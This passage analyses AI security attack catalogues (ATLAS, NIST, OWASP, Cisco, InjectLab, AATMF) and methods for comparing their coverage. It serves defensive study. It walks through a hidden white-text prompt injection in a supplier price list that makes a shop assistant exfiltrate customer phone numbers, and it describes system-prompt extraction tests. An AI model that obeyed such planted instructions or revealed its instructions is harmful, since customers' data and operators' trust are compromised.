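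Cisco differs most from the other catalogues in treating security and safety together. Chang and colleagues define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on their availability and integrity, and AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. The argument for combining them is that attackers often use a security technique to cause a safety failure, for example by jailbreaking a model so that it writes malware. A company that tests its jailbreak defences separately from its content filters may not learn which kinds of content each jailbreak gets through.

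This is a sensible reason to test the two together, but a weaker reason to count them together. Cisco's 112 sub-techniques include all 25 of its categories of harmful content, such as profanity, animal abuse and unauthorised legal advice, under a single technique called Harmful Content. These categories describe the topic of a model's output, and several can occur without an attacker. Excluding them leaves 87 sub-techniques, which is the fairer number to compare with the sub-techniques in ATLAS.

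One further list covers 14 types of threat to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and another covers 22 types of supply-chain threat. Both refer back to the main hierarchy.

Chang and colleagues argue that simply using ATLAS isn't enough because it has gaps in its coverage of content safety, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and multi-agent systems. They also object that it relies on documented attacks instead of including ones that may emerge, and that it doesn't prescribe controls or governance practices.

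The point about content safety is correct, though ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, not harmful outputs. The criticism about agents was partly out of date by December 2025, because ATLAS had added its agent techniques that September. On controls, ATLAS links its techniques to mitigations, and Chang and colleagues say that Cisco's own first release doesn't yet map controls comprehensively.

Cisco does not limit its catalogue to documented attacks, so it can warn of an attack before anyone has carried it out. However, readers have to work out for themselves which entries describe real events.

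In Cisco's framework report, AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the main text but Goal Manipulation in the appendix. It is therefore safer to quote a Cisco technique by name as well as by number.

### One attack in four catalogues

Suppose the shop's assistant can search a folder of supplier documents, look up customers and open web pages. An attacker posing as a supplier sends in a price list with an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is to look up the last 50 customers' phone numbers and add them to the end of a web address the attacker controls.

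A week later, an employee asks what the supplier charges for lamps. The assistant retrieves the price list, follows the instruction in the hidden line and opens the address. The attacker's server log now contains the phone numbers. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who found injections that send out a user's uploaded data in much the same way.

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it finds documents and adds them to the model's input. The term appears in one of the ATLAS entries.

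| Catalogue | Closest entries | What they record | What they omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070); LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | The planting of the document, the injection and the theft as separate steps; a case study would add their order and the exact text | How the risk ranks against others |
| NIST | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015), under privacy; Compromising Connected Resources (NISTAML.039) | The attacker's objective and the capability needed (resource control), with research and mitigations | The order of the steps and how the attacker got the document into the folder |
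| OWASP | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026); Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026); Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026) | The attack, the damage and the weakness that made it possible, with countermeasures | The order of the steps; a separate entry for indirect injection |
| Cisco | Indirect Prompt Injection (AITech-1.2); Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling (AISubtech-8.2.3) | The method of injection and the way the data left | The order of the steps; the exact text and tools, which are procedures |

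OWASP's agentic list would also apply, since the attacker hijacks the assistant's goal and misuses its tools.

If the hidden line only made the assistant quote a false price, the attacker would still use the same document, white text and kind of instruction. In NIST's taxonomy, the attack would move from privacy to integrity because the attacker's objective would be different. In ATLAS, the entries for the poisoned document and the injection would stay the same, and only the last step would change.

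The data could also leave through an image link in the assistant's answer. When the chat window automatically loads the image from the attacker's server, it sends the phone numbers in the link, so the assistant no longer has to open a web page itself. In OWASP's list, Improper Output Handling then also applies, because Invicti notes that it now covers software that automatically fetches whatever the model's output refers to. In NIST's, the attacker's objective is still privacy, because the attacker wants the same data.

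The catalogues disagree even about where to put the planted document. Vassilev and colleagues describe "knowledge base poisoning" as a way to carry out indirect prompt injection, while Cisco lists a sub-technique with the same name under Training Data Poisoning. The assistant never trained on the price list and read it only when answering a question, so a defender who checks the training data would find nothing wrong.

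### Why so few entries match one to one

Some entries in the NIST and Cisco taxonomies do match. Membership inference is NISTAML.033 in NIST's and AITech-8.1 in Cisco's, and model extraction is NISTAML.031 and AITech-10.1 respectively. Researchers had settled on names and definitions for these attacks before either taxonomy appeared, which probably explains the agreement.

Most entries are harder to match because the catalogues classify different things. ATLAS classifies the steps in an attack, and NIST classifies attacks by their objective and what they require. OWASP lists risks of several kinds, while Cisco mixes attack methods with types of content. OWASP's Excessive Agency, for instance, has no equivalent among NIST's attack classes, because the developer, not an attacker, gives the assistant too many permissions. The nearest NIST entries are the attacks that those permissions make more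 damaging.

Misinformation fits even less well. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes inaccuracy that arises without an attacker, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. OWASP puts this under LLM07, and Cisco puts it under Hallucinations / Misinformation.

Similar names can also mislead. In NIST's taxonomy, the altered stop sign is an example of evasion. Cisco's Adversarial Evasion objective, however, has sub-techniques with titles such as Targeted Model Fingerprinting and Conditional Attack Execution, which appear to cover attacks that take effect only against a chosen model or in a chosen environment. The altered stop sign seems to fit better under Cisco's Image Manipulation, which belongs to Goal Hijacking, or under Sensor Spoofing.

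To help readers move between catalogues, the OWASP GenAI Security Project has released a crosswalk, a table that matches its guidance to other security and compliance frameworks. The 2026 list also has an appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti reports that the appendix specifies the version of each framework, so that later changes don't make the mappings wrong unnoticed.

The nine include ATLAS and two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. But the appendix doesn't map to NIST's attack taxonomy, so a team that starts from Excessive Agency can't use the appendix to find the relevant NIST attacks.

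## What separates a tactic-level catalogue from a procedure-level one?

Two catalogues of attack steps can be hard to match when one describes the steps in more detail. An entry in one may cover any theft of passwords, while an entry in the other gives the command the thief typed. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains why MITRE chose the levels of detail that ATLAS later borrowed.

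### One attack at four levels

Their example adds detail to the password theft used earlier to introduce these levels. The attacker is APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, and LSASS is the Windows process that holds the passwords in its memory. The table's last column gives examples of decisions that each level could support.

| Level | How ATT&CK records the theft | A decision it supports |
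|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Credential Access | Whether to spend more on protecting passwords next year |
| Technique | OS Credential Dumping | Which kinds of defence to compare or buy |
| Sub-technique | LSASS Memory | Which process to watch and which logs to keep |
| Procedure | APT28 used PowerShell to inject code into lsass.exe and read the passwords in its memory | What test to run, and what a detection rule should look for |

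A company's directors can plan with the top row. If most of last year's intruders managed to steal passwords, the directors might pay for stronger login checks without knowing what LSASS is. An engineer writing an alarm can do little with the words "Credential Access" and needs the bottom two rows.

The levels don't nest perfectly. This one procedure involves PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory, which are separate entries in ATT&CK.

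The same coding works for the attack on the shop's assistant, in which a supplier's price list contained a hidden instruction. The tactic for its last step is Exfiltration, and the technique is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. It needs no sub-technique, and many ATT&CK techniques have none. The procedure is the instruction, written in white text, for the assistant to add 50 phone numbers to a web address.

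A manager who knows the tactic might ask whether the assistant needs access to customers' phone numbers at all. The technique suggests restricting the web addresses the assistant can open. A tester needs the procedure to check whether that restriction works, by putting a similar price list in a test copy of the system.

### How finely should a catalogue divide attacks?

Strom and colleagues call ATT&CK a mid-level model. They place STRIDE and the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's model of the stages of an intrusion, above it. These higher-level models help people understand an attacker's goals, but they don't describe individual actions or connect them to particular defences. They place databases of malware and of code that exploits specific software flaws below ATT&CK. These databases are very precise, but they give little idea of when or why an attacker would use what they list.

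MITRE's contributors still have to decide whether a newly observed behaviour should get its own entry. Strom and colleagues suggest they ask, among other things, whether the behaviour needs a different detection method, whether a different defence would stop it, and whether defenders would treat it separately. If the answers are no, it probably belongs in an existing entry.

This approach is sensible because it adds an entry only when defenders need to do something different. Suppose two price lists contain the same hidden instruction, one in English and one in French. If the same safeguard stops both, one entry is enough. An instruction hidden in a photograph might need a separate entry, since a filter that reads only text would miss it.

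By 2020, some techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK were very broad and others described a single narrow behaviour, which made the matrix large and hard to understand. MITRE introduced sub-techniques that year to make the techniques more consistent in breadth and reduce their number.

MITRE made the same change to its catalogue for industrial control systems in April 2026. The release notes list nine techniques that became sub-techniques, including Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, which now both come under Insecure Credentials. The number of techniques in a catalogue can therefore fall even when it still covers the same attacks.

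### General entries last longer, but detailed ones can be tested

Strom and colleagues expect tactics to stay relatively static because attackers' goals are unlikely to change. The history of ATT&CK mostly supports this. Its first public version, in 2015, had 9 tactics and 96 techniques. The Enterprise part of version 20 has 15 tactics but 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Some of that growth comes from wider scope, since the 2015 version covered only Windows.

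The lowest levels can grow quickly. According to MITRE, the industrial catalogue went from 96 analytics (descriptions of how to detect an attack in particular logs) to 302 between versions 19 and 20, which were less than six months apart. The number of tactics stayed at 12, and the number of techniques fell by one.

General entries are also easier to apply, because an analyst can label a password theft without knowing how the thief did it. But they merge attacks that a defender has to handle differently. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network they are in, and ATT&CK classifies this as System Network Configuration Discovery. A company whose rule records every use of ipconfig might believe it has dealt with the technique, but the rule will miss an intruder who gets the same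 details from the PowerShell command Get-NetIPConfiguration.

A case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, summarised in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, found that detection rules could cover a high share of ATT&CK techniques and still miss some of the ways an attacker might carry them out.

Procedures avoid this problem because they're specific enough to run as tests, but there are a great many of them. Tidal Cyber (2026), a company that sells a defence product built around procedures, claims a library of more than 20,000, about 28 times the number of techniques and sub-techniques in Enterprise ATT&CK. The company complains that technique mapping has become "a proxy for security assurance". That criticism is fair, though it also helps sell the product. No library can be complete, because attackers keep changing their methods and, as Strom and colleagues point out,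 defenders often can't know every procedure in advance.

Procedures for attacking language models probably go out of date especially fast. A prompt that gets past one version of a model may fail against the next, and passing a test that uses that prompt is then very weak evidence that the model is secure. The broader label "prompt injection" will stay accurate as long as models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

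### What the split of Defense Evasion cost

Tactics occasionally change, and changing them can take a lot of work. Defense Evasion, which ATT&CK split in April 2026, had more than 40 techniques, according to Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*. These included disguising malware as part of Windows and switching off security software.

Cyber Security 360 reports that MITRE split the category because it covered two different behaviours, hiding and breaking through, so defenders were using it to answer two questions. If an attacker hides, the security tools still work and the defender has to spot odd behaviour among normal activity, but if the attacker disables a tool, the defender first has to notice that it has stopped working.

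Version 19 replaced the tactic with two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. People who used the labels had to adapt, although, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) notes, no attacker changed their behaviour that day.

Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, shows the work involved. The first difficulty is that Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. Each alert in Elastic's software keeps the label its rule had when the alert was created. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about both hiding and impairing defences, along with new alerts about hiding alone.

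Suppose a company had 100 Defense Evasion alerts in March, 60 for hiding and 40 for disabled tools. In June it faces the same attacks, but a chart that counts TA0005 now shows only the 60 hiding alerts. A manager could easily conclude that attacks had fallen by 40%.

Elastic recommends searching for both identifiers to get a continuous count. This search may still miss a few alerts, because MITRE moved some techniques from Defense Evasion to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

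Below the tactic level, MITRE also merged the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and renumbered the remaining sub-techniques. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to remap the rules they wrote themselves. For each rule still under the old tactic, they must decide whether it catches attackers avoiding detection or disabling a defence. A rule that detects changes to Windows settings might catch both.

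The split was probably worth making, since the old category had become too broad to guide a defender. It made less work for teams that had recorded more than the tactic. Masquerading, for example, is still T1036, so a record with that number needs only a new tactic. A team that had also kept a description of what the attacker did could recode almost any of its records.

### InjectLab: one test for each technique

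Because ATLAS is general, some researchers have written more detailed catalogues. *InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) argues that ATLAS lacks fine-grained entries for attacks made through prompt text. InjectLab has only 6 tactics and 19 techniques, but each technique comes with a test rule. This idea comes from Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests for ATT&CK techniques.

A rule is a short file with five fields: an identifier, a name, a prompt to send, an example of a safe answer and an example of an unsafe one. One technique, PI-T004, is to try to extract a model's hidden instructions by asking for a summary. For the shop, the prompt might ask the assistant to summarise everything it was told before the conversation began. The safe answer would be a refusal, and the unsafe one might include the largest refund the assistant can approve without asking. To detect the technique, Howard suggests flagging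 users who repeatedly ask the model what its instructions are.

This is much easier to act on than a general entry for prompt injection, but the testing program only displays a list of tests and copies the chosen prompt to the clipboard. The user then has to paste it into the system under test and judge the answer. The program loads only the first prompt in each file and neither of the two example answers, so the user has to open the file to see them. Howard kept the program simple so that students and small organisations could use it, and mentions automatic testing as a possible addition.

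Passing all 19 tests would be weak evidence of safety in any case, because it would show only that the system resisted 19 particular prompts on one occasion. Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, and a model that refuses one request for its instructions may comply with a slightly different one.

InjectLab and ATLAS also use the level names differently. InjectLab defines a tactic as an attacker's high-level objective and lists Prompt Injection as one, while ATLAS treats it as a technique. ATLAS's choice makes more sense because people inject prompts to achieve something else, such as stealing data. Comparing the two catalogues "at the tactic level" would therefore mean comparing different things.

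### AATMF: more attacks, or more wordings?

The Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework (AATMF) attempts far more detail. Its creator, Kai Aizen, claims 240 techniques, more than 2,152 procedures and more than 4,980 prompts, arranged under 15 tactics. The figures come from SnailSploit's *AATMF v3.1 vs MITRE ATLAS*, his own comparison of the two catalogues, in which he discloses that he created AATMF. He recommends using ATLAS for reports to directors and regulators, and AATMF for testing systems and building detection rules.

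That division of labour fits the strengths of the two levels. His claim that AATMF has "3.6× more granular coverage" is weaker. He divides AATMF's 240 techniques by the 66 in ATLAS, leaving out the 46 sub-techniques ATLAS also had. Including them reduces the ratio to 2.1. Using the larger ATLAS release of November 2025, published three months before AATMF v3.1, reduces it to 1.7.

The corrected ratio still compares numbers of entries, and it isn't clear that each AATMF entry is a distinct attack. The tactic Prompt and Context Subversion includes the techniques System Prompt Extraction, Permission Escalation Claims and Instruction Prefix/Suffix. Going by their names, the first describes what the attacker wants, the second describes a lie the attacker tells, and the third describes where the attacker puts the instruction. A message that began by claiming to come from the administrator and then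 asked for the hidden instructions could arguably count as all three.

There is a similar doubt about the procedures. The tactic for attacks on AI agents has 16 techniques and 160 procedures, an average of exactly ten per technique. The author may have set out to write ten for each. That makes the total a poor guide to how many ways there are to attack an agent, though it doesn't prove that any of the procedures are duplicates.

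AATMF also uses "procedure" differently from ATT&CK. In ATT&CK, a procedure is something an attacker has done in a real intrusion, whereas AATMF's procedures are methods for testers, drawn from its author's red-team research. Its total of 2,152 procedures is therefore not a count of observed attacks.

One way to test whether two prompts are different attacks is to see whether the same defence stops both. Suppose 40 prompts ask a model to play a character with no rules. If one change to the model's training defeats all 40, a defender could reasonably treat them as one attack. If ten still work, those ten may exploit a different weakness. SnailSploit reports no such test, so the number of distinct attacks in AATMF is unknown.

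Different wordings of the same attack are still useful to a tester, because a model may refuse one and comply with another. AATMF's thousands of prompts could be a much better test set than InjectLab's 19, even if they represent fewer than 240 distinct attacks.

AATMF also gives each technique a risk score. SnailSploit prints the formula as

Risk = (L × I × E) / 6 × (D / 6) × R × C

Here L is likelihood and I is impact, each from 1 to 5. E is how easy the attack is to exploit and D is how hard it is to detect, each from 1 to 6. R, for reversibility, goes up to 1.2, and C, for the potential to cause further damage, goes up to 1.5. The maximum score is therefore 25 × 1 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 45. Yet the article gives Browser Automation Hijacking a score of 265 and starts its "critical" rating at 250. Leaving out the first division by 6 would raise the maximum to 270, so the formula may contain a misprint.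 As printed, it can't produce the published scores, which is a reason to be wary of the article's claim that each score is "a calculation" rather than a judgement.

### When the label is right but the intent is unclear

Even the most detailed label may not show whether an attack took place. Administrators run ipconfig to fix network faults, and the log entry looks the same when an intruder runs it.

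Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, call a technique ambiguous if the available observations aren't enough to determine whether the intent was malicious or benign. Two analysts could agree on the label, such as System Network Configuration Discovery, and still not know whether the intent was malicious.

The authors, who work at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, suggest three kinds of context that can help:

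- Peripheral context comes from outside the network, such as a warning that a group is attacking hospitals.
- Chain-level context is what else happened before, after or at the same time.
- Technique-level context covers who acted, what exactly they did, when they did it and where in the network.

For example, a payroll clerk's account might run ipconfig at three in the morning and then look for shared folders on other machines. Either action could be innocent, but together they are suspicious. Feffer and colleagues call this loose correlation, in which several techniques involve the same user or machine. For detecting a known tool or group, they recommend direct correlation, in which one action depends on the success of another. They found that the drawbacks of requiring a strict sequence often outweighed the benefits.

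The same approach would help the shop. An employee who asks the assistant for 50 customers' phone numbers may be planning deliveries. But if the assistant looks up the numbers right after reading a supplier's price list, then opens an unfamiliar web address, the order of events reveals the attack.

A follow-up, *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026), covers which logs a defender should collect. Cunningham and Feffer score each source on six measures, including how precise it is, how much data it generates and how easily an attacker could avoid it. They also trained an AI model to extend the scoring to more groups of techniques. Seven companies, including Microsoft and Citigroup, helped validate the scores, but the article gives no error rates. Neither publication measures how often analysts agree on a label.

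### Do two analysts choose the same label?

Agreement between analysts matters whenever people count labels. If two banks count different numbers of prompt injections in similar incidents, the attacks may differ, or the banks' analysts may apply the label differently.

The percentage of cases on which two analysts agree is a poor measure by itself, because some agreement happens by luck, especially when there are few labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

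κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement depends on how often each analyst uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In an invented example, two analysts label the same 100 steps from incident reports, and each assigns five techniques to a fifth of the steps apiece. They would be expected to agree by chance on 5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 20%, of the steps. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.63.

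Now they label the same steps with 20 sub-techniques, using each one for a twentieth of the steps. The agreement expected by chance falls to 20 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 5%. If they agree on 50% of the steps, kappa is (0.50 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.47. Part of the drop from 70% to 50% comes from fewer matches by chance, but agreement is worse even after correcting for chance. With results like these, the team would do better to compare its incidents with other teams' at the technique level, and to use sub-techniques when the evidence is clear.

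If a report isn't specific enough to identify an ATT&CK sub-technique, Strom and colleagues tell analysts to use the parent technique. This prevents guessing but creates a new source of disagreement, since analysts may differ on whether the evidence is sufficient.

Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, measured agreement on real ATT&CK labels. They had labelled the attackers' behaviour in 150 threat reports. Two researchers independently checked 147 labels from 25 of those reports, marking each one as supported, partially supported or unsupported.

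The researchers gave the same verdict on 132 of the 147 labels, or 90%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. The gap is mainly because each researcher marked 119 labels as supported, so they would agree about two-thirds of the time by chance. Das and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises a clash between "supported" and "unsupported" more than a smaller difference. They call the result substantial agreement, in line with a widely used scale.

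After discussing their disagreements, the researchers dropped 9 labels and changed 25. Almost a quarter of the original labels needed correction, even though the two checkers had agreed on 90% of their verdicts.

Choosing a label from scratch is probably harder than checking one. The researchers could see the proposed label and had three verdicts to choose from, whereas an analyst without a proposed label has nearly 700 techniques and sub-techniques. Das and colleagues also don't report agreement separately for techniques and sub-techniques, so their results can't confirm the pattern in the invented example. They mention an earlier dataset, CTI-HAL, whose creators also found substantial agreement on ATT&CK labels in 81 reports.

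Labelling is difficult partly because related techniques often involve the same basic operations on a computer. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) call it "inherently ambiguous" to assign an isolated action to a single technique. They gave language models condensed records of 347 tests, each designed to imitate a known technique on a Linux computer. The best model they ran on their own machines had the right technique among its first five guesses in 67% of the tests. A more powerful cloud model did 24 to 28 percentage points better. These results suggest that the evidence often fits several labels, although they measure the accuracy of software rather than agreement among analysts.

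All of these studies concern ATT&CK, and none measures agreement on ATLAS labels. ATLAS techniques are newer, and some are easy to confuse. For the supplier's price list, one analyst might record RAG Poisoning, another indirect prompt injection, and a third both. A study of ATLAS would need several analysts to label the same incidents independently, with separate results for techniques and sub-techniques. Without such a study, two organisations' ATLAS counts could differ because their analysts label incidents differently, even if the attacks were similar.

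## How can the coverage of two catalogues be compared?

Coverage is the share of a stated reference list of attacks that a catalogue can describe:

coverage = entries on the list that the catalogue can describe / all entries on the list

Suppose a bank lists 20 attacks it is worried about, and ATLAS has a suitable entry for 15 of them. ATLAS then covers 75% of the bank's list. It doesn't follow that ATLAS covers 75% of all attacks on AI, because nobody has a complete list of those.

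Unlike a count of entries, this figure would not rise if MITRE split one ATLAS technique into five.

### What changes the score

The result depends most on who wrote the reference list. Every catalogue covers 100% of its own entries, so a publisher that grades other catalogues against its own will always come first. If the reference list is Cisco's 112 sub-techniques, ATLAS can score at most 78%, because 25 of them are categories of harmful content, which are outside ATLAS's scope. OWASP's Top 10 would probably score badly against a list of ATLAS techniques, because it has no entries for preparatory steps such as searching journals for details of a victim's model.

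The next choice is how to treat partial matches. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes new threats for systems made of several AI agents and rates how well an OWASP guide already covers them. It rates the spread of one agent's invented answer to other agents as partially covered, under Tool Misuse and Memory Poisoning, because OWASP treats such errors as isolated events. It rates another threat, in which an agent confuses material from agents with different roles, as not covered.

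How partial matches are counted can change a coverage score a good deal. A catalogue that fully matches five attacks on a list of ten, partly matches three and misses two has 50% coverage if partial matches count as zero, 65% if they count as half and 80% if they count in full.

A lenient rule for matching entries favours vague catalogues. Under such a rule, a catalogue with the single entry "Attack on an AI system" would cover every other catalogue but would be useless. A comparison therefore needs a rule about how specific a match must be. One reasonable rule is that an entry counts as a match only if it would lead a defender to a suitable defence.

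The third choice is which release of a catalogue to use. In September 2025, MITRE added the technique AI Agent Context Poisoning to ATLAS, with a sub-technique for planting false information in an agent's memory. Someone comparing ATLAS with a list that included memory poisoning would have found no exact match for it that August, but would have found one in October.

### Weighting attacks by incidents

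Plain coverage treats every attack on the list as equally important. A company may care more about how many real incidents a catalogue can describe:

incident-weighted coverage = incidents of types the catalogue can describe / all incidents

In an invented example, a trade association has records of 200 incidents, which fall into ten types of attack. Catalogue A describes eight of the types and catalogue B describes the other two.

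| | Catalogue A | Catalogue B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types described | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Coverage | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents described | 60 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Incident-weighted coverage | 30% | 70% |

A scores four times as high as B on the first measure and less than half as high on the second, and both figures are correct. A security team deciding what to fix this month would learn more from B, but a team planning a thorough test of a new product would also want A's eight types. Together the two catalogues cover everything on the list, so using both may be best.

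Incidents also differ in how much damage they do. If the 60 incidents that A describes cost $500,000 each and the 140 that B describes cost $50,000 each, A's incidents account for $30 million of the $37 million lost. Weighted by losses, A's coverage is 81%, again higher than B's.

Weighting gives a catalogue no credit for including an attack that no one has used yet, because that attack's weight is zero. Many incidents also involve more than one type of attack. The theft of phone numbers from the shop's assistant began with a planted document, continued with an indirect prompt injection and ended when the assistant sent out the data. A catalogue might describe the injection but have no entry for how the data was sent out, so the analyst has to decide beforehand whether describing one step counts as covering the incident.

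### One list for both ATLAS and NIST

A fair comparison of two catalogues needs an independent list of attacks to check both against. Kiribuchi and colleagues come close to providing one, since they match their own list to both ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. However, they say that the sources cited in the NIST report played a substantial role in their analysis, so their list isn't wholly independent.

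A list that sorts attacks by technical method, rather than by type of system or the attacker's aim, is more suitable for measuring coverage than NIST's index, where model poisoning would count three times. Two other NIST entries, Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs, describe the same attacks in terms of different objectives.

They found no counterpart in ATLAS for five attacks:

- Attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows part of someone's record uses the model to work out a missing detail, such as income.
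- Property inference, which reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a disease.
- Prompt stealing, in which the attacker works out the prompt that produced a particular output, such as a picture.
- Adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training that removes a model's safeguards.
- Rowhammer, in which the attacker accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, where part of a model may be stored.

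The NIST taxonomy lacked only two of their attacks, adversarial fine-tuning and code injection. An attacker can inject code by hiding a malicious program in a model file, so that it runs when the victim opens the file. ATLAS has entries for this. NIST may have omitted it deliberately, since its taxonomy excludes conventional attacks on computers.

Kiribuchi and colleagues don't give percentages, but readers can easily calculate them from the tables. The list has 11 main types of attack, or 16 if gathering information about training data is replaced by its six subtypes.

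| How the matches are counted | ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 11 main types | 8 (73%) | 9 (82%) |
| 16 entries, using the authors' own judgements | 11 (69%) | 14 (88%) |
| 16 entries, with near matches added | 13 (81%) | 15 (94%) |

NIST has higher coverage in every row, but dividing one type into six is alone enough to increase its lead from 9 percentage points to 19. The last row counts ATLAS as covering attribute and property inference. ATLAS had no entry for either, but Kiribuchi and colleagues match the parent type of both to an ATLAS technique for extracting information by querying a model. The row also counts NIST's "fine-tuning circumvention" as a match for adversarial fine-tuning.

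Stricter matching would narrow NIST's lead over ATLAS. Kiribuchi and colleagues match Rowhammer to NIST's entry for model extraction, but an attacker can also use Rowhammer to damage a model without copying it. They match prompt stealing to NIST's entry for data extraction, which is mostly about recovering training data. Without these two matches, NIST covers 12 of the 16 attacks (75%), one more than ATLAS.

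Two catalogues can cover the same attack in different levels of detail. Prompt injection is a single entry on the list, but it corresponds to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four techniques in ATLAS, including one for jailbreaks and one for RAG poisoning. Each catalogue still gets one point for it when coverage is scored.

For a team choosing which catalogues to read, overlap matters more than ranking. By the authors' judgements, ATLAS and NIST together cover 15 of the 16 attacks, all except adversarial fine-tuning. NIST covers four attacks that ATLAS lacks, and ATLAS covers one that NIST lacks.

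### Has ATLAS filled the gaps since?

The NIST figures are still current because Kiribuchi and colleagues used the March 2025 edition, which NIST hasn't replaced. The ATLAS figures come from an earlier release, since the technique names in the table use "ML", as in Extract ML Model, where MITRE now uses "AI".

The September 2025 release filled none of the five gaps. MITRE lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all of which concern AI agents or the services and documents they use. One covers prompt injections that take effect only after a trigger. None is about inferring attributes or properties of training data, stealing prompts, fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards or changing bits in memory.

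ATLAS then gained another 35 techniques by May 2026. Any of these could match one of the five attacks, so a comparison should present the 69% as a figure for early 2025, not for ATLAS today. Someone could update the figure in an afternoon using MITRE's data file. Searching for the five names wouldn't be enough, because MITRE might use a different name for the same attack.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

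The most ambitious attempt to score frameworks so far is about multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a job, share memory and use tools. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats. They wrote the paper for Crew Scaler, an organisation then applying for non-profit status, in response to a request for information from NIST.

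To make the list, they first compiled a technical description of multi-agent systems, which had 86 chapters and ran to thousands of pages. They then prompted a generative AI model to reason like an attacker about each component, connection and pattern of operation. The model had to explain why each threat differed from the risks of a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats.

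An expert with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates for accuracy and scope, and the team revised or removed those that failed. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories, including memory poisoning, data leakage and exploiting trust between agents. The method section doesn't explain how about 1,700 candidates became 193, and it still gives the total as about 1,700 when describing the steps after the expert's review.

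Some of the threats illustrate what an attack catalogue could miss. In one, a system asks a person to approve risky actions but goes ahead if no one answers within two hours. An attacker submits a request on Friday evening, and the system approves it before anyone returns on Monday. If the shop's assistant handled large refunds this way, a fraudster could get one without tricking the model.

Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on each threat. A framework's coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2, so a 2 counts as much as a 3.

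| Framework | Coverage | Threats out of 193 | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 126 | Highest overall, and highest for the design of a system |
| Generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office | 62.2% | 120 | Highest for development and for operation |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a security framework for AI agents | 62.2% | 120 | Most specific about system architecture, apart from OWASP |

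OWASP's lead, calculated from the percentages, is only six threats, so a second person who scored those six differently could find that all three frameworks cover the same number.

The 16 frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, with an average of 1.231. This category covers the fact that AI agents can behave differently when given the same task twice, so a system may pass a security test and later fail the same test. Because the lowest possible score is 1, at most 23% of the scores in this category can have been 2 or more. Data leakage had the next lowest average, 1.340, so at most 34% of its scores can have been 2 or more. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

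These low averages are probably more informative than the ranking, because changing a handful of scores would reorder the top three, while the frameworks would need many more points for non-determinism to look well covered.

### How far to trust the multi-agent scores

With 16 frameworks and 193 threats, the study needed 3,088 judgements. Its method section doesn't specify whether a person or an AI model made them, or whether anyone checked a sample. By contrast, for *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), an audit of three governance frameworks, five researchers read the documents line by line and four industry experts validated the results. The researchers could still have been wrong, but disagreements between them could have been noticed.

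The choice of risks on the list also biases the results. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to leave out risks that NIST's publications, including its attack taxonomy, already address. This makes sense for a study of what is new about multi-agent systems, but a low score for NIST's taxonomy would partly reflect how they built the list. A catalogue that describes attacks on single models very well would likewise get little credit for it.

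Parts of the list overlap. One threat is that suggestions shown inside a document or code editor can run tools without the user seeing what they do. It appears under both visibility gaps in the user interface and tool selection errors, in nearly the same words. If both entries count towards the total, a framework that covers this threat gets credit for it twice.

Some entries aren't attacks. One describes a company that loses the records of where its data came from when it moves to a different database supplier. An attacker could exploit this loss, but there is no obvious reason to list it in a catalogue of attack techniques.

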